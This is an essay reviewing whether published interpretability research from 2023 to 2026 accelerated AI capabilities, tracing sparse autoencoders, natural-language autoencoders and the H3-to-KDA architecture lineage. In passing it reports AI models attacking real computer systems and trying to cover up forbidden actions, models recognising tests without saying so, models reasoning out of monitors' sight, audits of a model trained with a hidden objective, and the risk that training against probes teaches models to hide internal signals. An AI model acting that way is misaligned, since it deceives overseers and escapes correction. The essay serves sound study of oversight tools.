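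Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a research group is keeping a result secret for safety or for profit, but the motive affects who gets to read it. Someone who fears that a finding will speed up AI wants to keep it from everyone who builds more powerful models, including colleagues, while someone who wants a competitive advantage gives it to those colleagues first. The accounts of DeepMind's rules contain no sign that its own model builders had to wait. If a company hides evidence that its model performs badly, customers and regulators may trust the model more than they should.

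A commercial embargo can still slow the spread of an idea. A six-month embargo on Anthropic's induction-head paper would have delayed its publication from March to September 2022, about three months before H3 appeared. The Stanford team would probably have needed longer to design H3, or would have designed it without the paper. But reviewers looking for commercially valuable papers might well not have embargoed this one, since it didn't present a better model and nobody had yet used it to build one.

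DeepMind's interpretability researchers kept publishing. They released a long account of failed experiments shortly before the newspaper's report, and they published a new research strategy that December.

### No public sign of a closed network

There is no public evidence that anyone built the network Soares proposed, in which people at different organisations would share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares wanted a large and thriving community, which would have had to recruit and so would probably have left some public trace, though a secret group might not.

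Collaboration between organisations mostly happened in the open. Sharkey and colleagues from Apollo, Anthropic, DeepMind, EleutherAI and several universities published a list of the field's unsolved problems. Informal private sharing also continued. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks wrote that he should probably explain publicly which uses of interpretability looked promising, instead of leaving his thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Hobbhahn and Chan had described a similar habit two years earlier.

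### Sparse autoencoders spread through public work

Nobody can compare the open field's progress with that of a closed research network, because no such network existed. But the history of sparse autoencoders shows how researchers used one another's public work and where they might have managed without it.

The basic idea was older than the debate. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) cite papers from 2018 and 2021 that used dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to interpret language models and their forerunners. Anthropic had also suggested this approach in its 2022 paper on superposition. In December 2022, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on one of the field's most important problems. They had done the work at Conjecture, a company with one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. They found that a sparse autoencoder with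 the right settings could recover known features from artificial data, but their evidence from a real language model was still tentative.

Outsiders took up the method within months. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the artificial experiment and posted the results in June 2023. With Sharkey and two others, they then applied the method to Pythia, a set of language models that EleutherAI had released for research. To judge whether the features made sense, they used OpenAI's technique for explaining neurons, in which GPT-4 writes an explanation that is then tested by using it to predict the neuron's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came out that September. The paper depended on public work from Conjecture, OpenAI and EleutherAI, and three of its five authors gave EleutherAI as their affiliation.

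Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. Its team had split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Anthropic had been working on superposition for longer than Conjecture, so it probably didn't need Conjecture's report for this. Openness mattered mainly because it gave the field two separate demonstrations on different models within a few weeks, so a reader who distrusted one team could look at the other's findings.

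OpenAI and Anthropic trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude in 2024, but outsiders could only read about most of the results. DeepMind released hundreds of trained autoencoders as Gemma Scope, which let outsiders run their own experiments without the expense of training them.

By the end of that year, researchers had found a few tasks where sparse autoencoders seemed to help. In one, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues used the autoencoders' features to find the parts that responded to gender and switch them off, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Another team found undesirable features in a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people like. But most of these studies covered a single example, and some compared the method with simpler ones more carefully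 than others did.

### Simple methods do just as well

DeepMind's team made a more demanding comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is an internal vector of the model and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Training sets $w$ and $b$. The rival detector replaces $h$ with the autoencoder's list of features and uses only a few of them. If those features correspond to real concepts, such a detector should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data, so it should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

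The autoencoder version did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni and Engels, both at MIT, reached a similar conclusion. They tested the method under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found that it did not beat simple alternatives overall. It had looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and faulty datasets, but simpler methods did about as well at those too. They released their code and used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, whose weights a company had made public. That release let outsiders show that the method was less useful than many people had hoped.

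Marks questioned how much the DeepMind result showed. He argued that even if an autoencoder perfectly identified every concept in a model, a detector built from a few of those concepts might not work better than a linear probe. Another commenter pointed out that the autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds a vector, so its detector is at a disadvantage.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that his change of mind was based on more than one experiment. Other attempts to use the autoencoders had failed, including one to make a model forget something, and the features had turned out to be incomplete and unreliable. He thought that if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find a good use for them.

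The two still agreed that sparse autoencoders could help researchers come up with hypotheses about a model. Marks also distinguished between evidence against autoencoders and evidence that a task doesn't need interpretability. In an exercise at Anthropic, auditors had to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did semantic search, which looks for relevant passages in the training data by meaning, without examining the model's internals.

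Later tests supported the doubts about the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, evaluated four leading designs on artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had done with its own method in 2022. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its input fairly well without finding most of the features that make it up.

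A closed group could also have discovered these problems, since DeepMind's researchers found them in their own experiments. But publication let a university team test the method independently and let Marks challenge the interpretation within days. Other groups also learned about the failures before they had spent as much time on the same experiments. 1a3orn had argued in 2023 that public tools get better because many people improve them. In this case, critics may have been at least as useful as people who improved the tools, because they helped others decide when to try something else.

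In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would instead work directly on problems that mattered for making AGI go well and measure its progress by experiment. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence on his team's change of plans had been safety research published by a competitor, Anthropic, on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

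### Turning internal activity into text

Subhash Kantamneni moved from MIT to Anthropic, where he helped lead work on a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a model receives an internal vector $h$ from the original and writes a description of it. Another copy, which has only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to produce the same vector. Training rewards the pair for making the result, $\hat{h}$, as close to $h$ as possible. The team measured success by

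$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many examples. A score of zero is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of one is perfect. The copies first learned from summaries of text, which brought them to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

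The formula does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The initial summaries and a penalty during training keep them readable, but they still contain invented details. For instance, when given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general themes more reliable than the details, and they checked important findings by other methods.

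In one such case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor tried to identify a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor had no access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

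The tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without mentioning it. They indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model represents. As a partial check, the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic, and the descriptions then indicated awareness less often.

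The method owed much to public research by other groups. Several had already trained models to answer questions about internal vectors, and others had turned text into vectors for steering. While preparing their paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned that a researcher named Chalnev had independently developed a very similar pair of models. If Anthropic had kept its version secret, others would probably have had the basic idea soon anyway, but they would have waited longer for evidence that it worked on a leading model and helped in audits. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for several open models.

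An even shorter chain followed later that year. Anthropic had published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers by averaging many measurements of how small changes in an internal vector affect the model's later computation. A LessWrong post then described a change that made the lens more accurate in early layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* on a new version that included this change. The new version also sorts the internal vectors into groups and mostly ignores those that give poor readings. They released the code and a demonstration on an open model. Openness clearly helped here, because Anthropic was able to adopt an outside improvement to its method within months of publishing it.

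### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account had proved difficult. The team now focused more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

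This was partly because people were losing other ways to supervise models. Developers had caught many problems by reading models' written reasoning, but newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know why, and the models' own accounts were not always enough.

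Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving more practical than explaining the model completely. In May, Anthropic had considered natural language autoencoders to require too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every vector they read. At 300 tokens per vector, reading one vector for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens. In December, Lindsey reported that Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools for translating internal activity into text. They were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

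## Whether published interpretability made models more capable, 2023 to 2026

Those who favoured secrecy in 2023 feared that capabilities researchers would use published interpretability findings to build more powerful models. By the end of 2026, this fear could be checked against what had happened since. A convincing example needs evidence that the designers of a better model credited a published finding or clearly worked from it. The gain also has to last as models grow, because many changes that help small networks stop helping large ones. Finally, there should be some reason to think the improvement would have come later without the publication.

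The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A laboratory can test a new layer by training a model with and without it, but nobody can observe how models would have developed if Anthropic had not published its induction-head paper in 2022. The public record is also incomplete, because companies rarely say that they have used a published tool.

### Mamba corrects H3

The longest trail starts with H3, whose designers had credited Anthropic's research on induction heads. One of them, Tri Dao, later developed a successor with Albert Gu. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao called H3 the basis of the best-known state-space designs but thought the usual explanation of why it worked was inadequate.

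H3 multiplies signals together so that its output depends on the text. Gu and Dao objected that this multiplication happens separately at each position, so it can't cope with changing distances between tokens. They let each token control the memory directly. In the simplest case, their layer computes

$$g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ is the memory and $g_t$ is a number between zero and one. When $g_t$ is close to zero, the layer ignores the token and keeps what it had. When $g_t$ is close to one, the token replaces the old contents. Gu and Dao called this selection.

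They tried it on selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore irrelevant ones scattered randomly among them.

| Surrounding design | Memory | Selective copying, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | Ordinary state-space model | 18.3 |
| H3 | Ordinary state-space model | 57.0 |
| No gates | Selective | 97.0 |
| H3 | Selective | 99.7 |
| Mamba | Selective | 99.8 |

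Most of the improvement came from the new memory, and adding H3's gates to it helped little. The other test was an induction task, which Gu and Dao took from mechanistic interpretability. They trained small models on strings of 256 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy was still perfect at more than a million tokens, while no other design worked on strings more than twice its training length.

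On ordinary language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, averaged 59.1%, and a Pythia model more than twice as large averaged 61.7%.

Gu and Dao clearly drew on interpretability research, but it is much less clear that they needed it. They wrote that both artificial tasks guided their design, and they cited Olsson and colleagues for one of them. However, other researchers had introduced selective copying in 2019 under another name, and Gu and Dao showed that the gates in older recurrent networks were a special case of their mechanism. Someone who knew that literature could have developed selection without knowing about induction heads.

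### The first recall tests were too easy

In the same month, a Stanford group that included some of Hyena's designers found that designs like H3 and Hyena still trailed attention on real text, even though those two had passed the borrowed tests almost perfectly (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023, *Zoology*). The group trained 17 language models and looked at which tokens accounted for the difference.

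They separated out tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text. A token counted if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text and was rare in the training data. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
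| H3, 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |
| Hyena, 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |

The recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for an average of 82% of the performance gap between attention and the alternative architectures. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

Arora and colleagues blamed the design of the earlier tests, which involved one lookup at a fixed place in the string and used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires several lookups at different distances and has a vocabulary of many thousands. They wrote a harder test with these features, which exposed the weakness. They also repaired it by adding operations that depend on the text to fewer than a tenth of the layers, which was enough to beat their transformer on the Pile.

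*Zoology* is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's researchers were right that this small skill matters a great deal in real language models. But the first tests based on that idea had passed designs that should have failed. Anyone who judged the danger of the induction-head paper by H3's near-perfect scores would have overestimated how much capability the paper had transferred.

Researchers then used the tests to search among designs. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) assembled small tasks on which a model could be trained in minutes. Several involved recall, with complications such as irrelevant tokens or keys several tokens long. Another drew on a newer interpretability finding, that early layers often gather information about several tokens into one. In this task, a model had to compress a random sequence into a single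 vector from which a small network could rebuild it.

They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that did better on the small tasks tended to have lower perplexity for the same training compute, especially among designs of the same family. The best new designs mixed different layer types and reduced perplexity by up to 20% compared with strong existing ones. In 2023 the quick tests had looked like the most useful thing H3's designers took from interpretability, and this study strengthens that view. It also shows how a finding can keep contributing to capabilities through a benchmark after engineers have discarded the first model it inspired.

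### The ideas reach very large models

This research would matter little to the safety debate if it worked only in small models. In September 2023, Lawrence Chan said that, as far as he knew, no gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. Since then, developers have used layers descended from this research in models hundreds of times larger than the biggest H3.

The route was indirect. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, Gated DeltaNet began as an improvement on Mamba2, Mamba's successor, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI then refined it into Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA. A KDA layer keeps a table $S$ that associates keys with values. For each new token, it lets old entries fade, looks up the value stored under the token's key, and writes in only the difference from the new value:

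$$\tilde S_t = \mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_t + b_t\,k_t\,\big(v_t - \tilde S_t^{\top}k_t\big)^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ sets how quickly each row fades and $b_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes. If a text first pairs "a" with "2" and later with "5", the layer can replace the "2" with the "5". A memory that only adds, as H3's can, would hold a blend of the two numbers. The table stays the same size, whereas ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token so far.

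Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combined KDA with ordinary attention in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token. It beat a model that used ordinary attention throughout, trained with the same recipe, on every task they evaluated. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75%, which is about what one would expect, since 20 of its 27 layers use KDA.

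Two traces of H3 remain in this design. One is the recall test. KDA's designers checked that small models could do associative recall on strings of up to 2,048 tokens, where Mamba2 failed. The other is the short convolution, which mixes each token's signal with those of the three tokens before it:

$$y_t = w_0x_t + w_1x_{t-1} + w_2x_{t-2} + w_3x_{t-3}$$

If $w_1$ is one and the other weights are zero, the convolution is H3's shift, which let a single layer connect a token with its predecessor. If $w_0$ and $w_1$ add up to one and the rest are zero, a convolution applied to keys mixes neighbouring keys, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022 to give one-layer transformers in-context learning. Kimi Linear applies short convolutions to its queries, keys and values before each KDA update. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, applies them to keys and values in all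 66 layers, and also to the outputs of attention and of the small network that follows it.

The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence of who learned from whom. Gu and Dao described H3's shift as a standard local convolution under another name, and engineers had used such convolutions long before anyone found an induction head. At most, interpretability research gave them a good explanation of why an operation that takes very little compute helps so much.

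In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a far larger model with the same kinds of layers. The announcement described it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, with short convolutions that again cover four tokens. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the new architecture, combined with better training and data, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, the company's previous model.

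Other developers have adopted KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes recent frontier models that combine such layers with either a few full attention layers or attention restricted to nearby tokens. Researchers also still use small recall tasks. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), a study of how to run these layers on Google's chips, includes one for two-layer models.

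H3's descendants therefore meet the requirement that gains last at scale, which weakens the reassurance people drew from Chan's remark. Interpretability's influence is harder to establish in the later models. H3, Mamba and the 2024 architecture search all drew openly on interpretability, but by the time of KDA the most important additions were the delta rule, the classical method of correcting a stored value by its error, and finer control over forgetting. Neither came from the study of transformer circuits. H3 and the large hybrid models would very likely exist by now even without Anthropic's paper, though they might have arrived later.

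### Attention sinks and gates

A second line of research began with the observation that many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call that token an attention sink. In standard attention, a head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A model can break down if engineers delete the first few tokens to save memory.

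One response is to add a gate after attention:

$$y = \sigma(W_g x)\odot \mathrm{Attention}(x)$$

The gate multiplies each part of the output by a number between zero and one. A head with nothing to contribute can then output almost nothing without having to put its attention somewhere harmless. As Raschka points out, this doesn't change how much computation attention takes, because the model still compares every pair of tokens. Kimi K3 has such gates in its full attention layers, but its designers changed many other things at the same time, so K3's results don't show how much the gates contributed.

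Engineers clearly benefited here from understanding what attention heads were doing, but safety researchers contributed little to that understanding. A team from MIT, Meta and elsewhere described attention sinks in September 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen team led the main study of gating in 2025. Both teams were trying to make language models work better. If every safety group had stopped publishing in April 2023, this research would probably have happened at about the same time.

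### Potts defends interpretability as a source of improvements

In August 2025 the Stanford professor Christopher Potts made the most direct public argument that interpretability improves models. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organising, in response to people who thought the field had achieved too little. Potts presented this effect, which had alarmed people in 2023, as a reason to take the field seriously.

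His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising an image classifier to find a better one. He also said the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, naming H3 and a later Stanford design called BASED. Another example was register tokens, extra blank inputs that improved vision transformers after researchers saw those models misusing parts of the image.

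Chan had used the Bitter Lesson to explain why such gains rarely last. Potts also answered this argument, denying that interpretability has to lead to elaborate designs full of human assumptions. Early transformers labelled each token with its absolute position, which worked badly on long texts, and making the models bigger wouldn't have fixed that. By studying the problem, researchers found schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long context windows possible.

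That is a good reply, but it depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts included informal analysis by engineers, and said that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave. Under a definition that broad, interpretability helped with nearly everything, but that has little bearing on whether to publish a paper about circuits, because engineers would keep examining their own models whatever Anthropic's interpretability team chose to do.

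Potts was less positive about safety. In spring 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing training and instructions, without using circuit analysis. Potts said he still had no safety success story to point to. He advised the field to get more concrete wins in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety".

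Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) used the same incident to argue the opposite. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release but had no way to investigate. Goodfire thought good interpretability tools might have let them trace the feeling to a specific change inside the model. This can be true even if Potts was right about what happened, because Goodfire was describing what might have happened with better tools.

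### Using interpretability to shape training

Goodfire later built the kind of tool it had described, which makes it the clearest case of a company selling interpretability partly as a way to train better models. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) explains the idea with a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate.

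During training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would affect its error. Goodfire compares this gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For feature $i$, it calculates

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_i(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction in the model, and $g_t$ is the gradient there. A large score suggests that the example would change how the model uses that feature. A developer could see that one set of features concerns arithmetic and another concerns pirates, and then try to keep only the first lesson. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviours.

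Its main early result was on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them and rewarded the model for avoiding them. The probe read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn the reward by changing its own internals. Hallucinations fell, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Goodfire has since applied probes to training data as well, and its April 2026 research list includes a method for finding the training examples that lead to undesirable behaviour.

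Fewer hallucinations make a model safer and more useful. Goodfire also expects its approach to let models learn more from each example, which would clearly be a capabilities gain, but it has not shown such a gain in a leading model.

#### The 2026 dispute

Goodfire's plans revived Hobbhahn and Chan's worry that developers would train models against interpretability tests. Some safety researchers wanted to use interpretability only to check finished models, and using it in training had been nicknamed "the most forbidden technique".

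One critic said Goodfire's business was to measure misalignment and train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder for everyone. Another thought the burden of proof was backwards, because companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide things.

A researcher who had worked on such methods replied that nobody yet knew which tools would stop working. Training against one probe might leave other probes, or more powerful methods, intact. The researcher worried most about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, since the model might end up with no internal signal that any probe could read. The researcher also guessed that using a model's internals purely for capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would interfere less with later audits than using them to remove deception. If so, the uses that worried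 people most in 2023 are among the less harmful to later audits.

They also disagreed about how soon a leading company could add these methods to its training system. The same researcher thought this was unlikely in the near future because it would be too much trouble. Someone else estimated that it would take a few days of work.

Goodfire proposed training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Developers would use methods that need little compute during training, which has to run them constantly, and slower, more thorough ones for a single check before release. The company conceded that this was still hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about how models represent things might all fail together. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, said he would endorse using the methods in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to this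 problem.

Goodfire also said it was not trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI. Critics asked whether it would promise not to sell to companies that were trying to. McGrath thought such companies were unlikely customers, since they would want exclusive rights and could easily build the technology themselves, but he declined to rule out selling to them. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or methods that helped alignment and slightly raised capabilities. One critic expected a leading company to buy Goodfire eventually, which would make any such promise less important.

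McGrath's answer shows why an interpretability company would find it hard to make the promise Soares had wanted from members of his network. The company would have to give up products that help with both safety and capabilities, and those may be most of what it can sell.

### Comparison with the general pace of progress

Even a real gain may be small compared with everything else that makes AI more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an improvement that makes training $g$ times as efficient is worth

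$$\text{months of progress} = 12\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln 6}$$

For Hyena, which saved about 18% of training computation, $g$ is about 1.22 and the gain is equivalent to about 40 days. This assumes the saving would have held up in large models, which nobody showed for Hyena itself. K3's 2.5-fold improvement is equivalent to about six months, but it covers everything Moonshot changed since K2, including the data. If a tenth of that improvement, on the same logarithmic scale, came from interpretability ideas, their contribution would be less than three weeks. The tenth is an illustrative guess.

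These figures probably overstate how far publication brought powerful AI forward, because they rest on the assumptions that nobody else would ever have found the gain and that one company's improvement moved the whole field. They may also understate the effect, because KDA's main attraction is that it reduces the compute and memory needed to process long texts, which a measure of training efficiency largely doesn't capture. Agents that work for hours generate very long texts, so using less memory could matter more to what AI systems can do than a small change in loss.

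Given this estimate, one 2023 guess looks high, namely that a field's publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. On the same logarithmic scale, a tenth of a sixfold yearly gain is a factor of about 1.2. The public cases fall far short of that, since published interpretability would have to supply another gain as large as Hyena's every year, and each would have to last at scale.

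### Later versions of the worry

The argument continued despite the lack of large gains. In October 2024, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compared interpretability researchers to the engineers of the American space programme. The United States had spent up to 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race, partly because a rocket that can reach a chosen spot on the Moon uses much the same technology as one that can hit a Soviet city. The post suggested that AI companies supported interpretability for a similar reason, since it could show them where their models were inefficient. It told researchers to ask who would cite their work, and to be suspicious of any safety job that came with money and prestige.

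The post's only technical evidence was a sentence by Hyena's designers about mechanistic interpretability benchmarks, so it relied on the same example as the arguments of 2023. Its claim about motives is also hard to test, because a company would pay for this research whether it wanted safer models or better ones. In a later note, the author mostly stood by the main claim, that interpretability can't save the world by itself and has strong potential to raise capabilities.

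Interpretability researchers became more open about wanting to improve models. A 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues included better training, faster inference and better network design among the goals of mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, most people in the debate had discussed such improvements as side effects that a careful researcher would try to limit.

In a later review of his August 2023 *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie withdrew the claim that interpretability would become too hazardous to publish as soon as it was useful. He now thought useful sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't raise capabilities much. He also noted that interpretability made it easier to remove abilities from a model than to add them. He still wouldn't have been very surprised if interpretability one day led to a new kind of AI that learned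 from far less data.

### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

| Prediction or concern in 2023 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ségerie: useful interpretability will be too hazardous to publish | Failed. Companies published tools that helped with audits, and Ségerie withdrew the claim |
| H3's kind of design probably won't become the best available | Mixed. Pure versions didn't replace transformers, but hybrids beat full attention in Moonshot's tests |
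| Hobbhahn and Chan: sparse coding is less likely to help capabilities than a fundamental insight | Held so far, though sparse autoencoders also disappointed as safety tools |
| Hobbhahn and Chan: solving superposition might lead to a much cheaper architecture | Untested, because nobody has solved it |
| Hobbhahn and Chan: developers may train against published tests | Goodfire trained against a probe of its own, which kept working |
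| Hobbhahn and Chan: better tools will help companies improve models faster | Impossible to judge from public information |
| Soares: serious capabilities gains will come before interpretability makes AI safe | Still open |

Soares's prediction is hard to assess because it was about what would happen if interpretability research succeeded. Anthropic and DeepMind have both moved away from trying to understand models completely, so the conditions he described have not been met. The small gains so far neither confirm his prediction nor count much against it. Lucius Bushnaq's prediction is hard to assess for the same reason. He expected that researchers who could write a good language model by hand would also be able to make massive capability gains, but nobody can write one by hand.

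The forecast about faster iteration matters most for how companies behave now, but it is also the one outsiders can say least about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models or a full account of how they train them. Outsiders therefore mostly can't tell whether these companies use descendants of H3, gates against attention sinks or interpretability tools that find faults in training data. Anthropic is known to have used such tools to find the faulty training examples that made an early Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. Fixing such faults makes Claude a better product, and only Anthropic knows how many others its tools have found.
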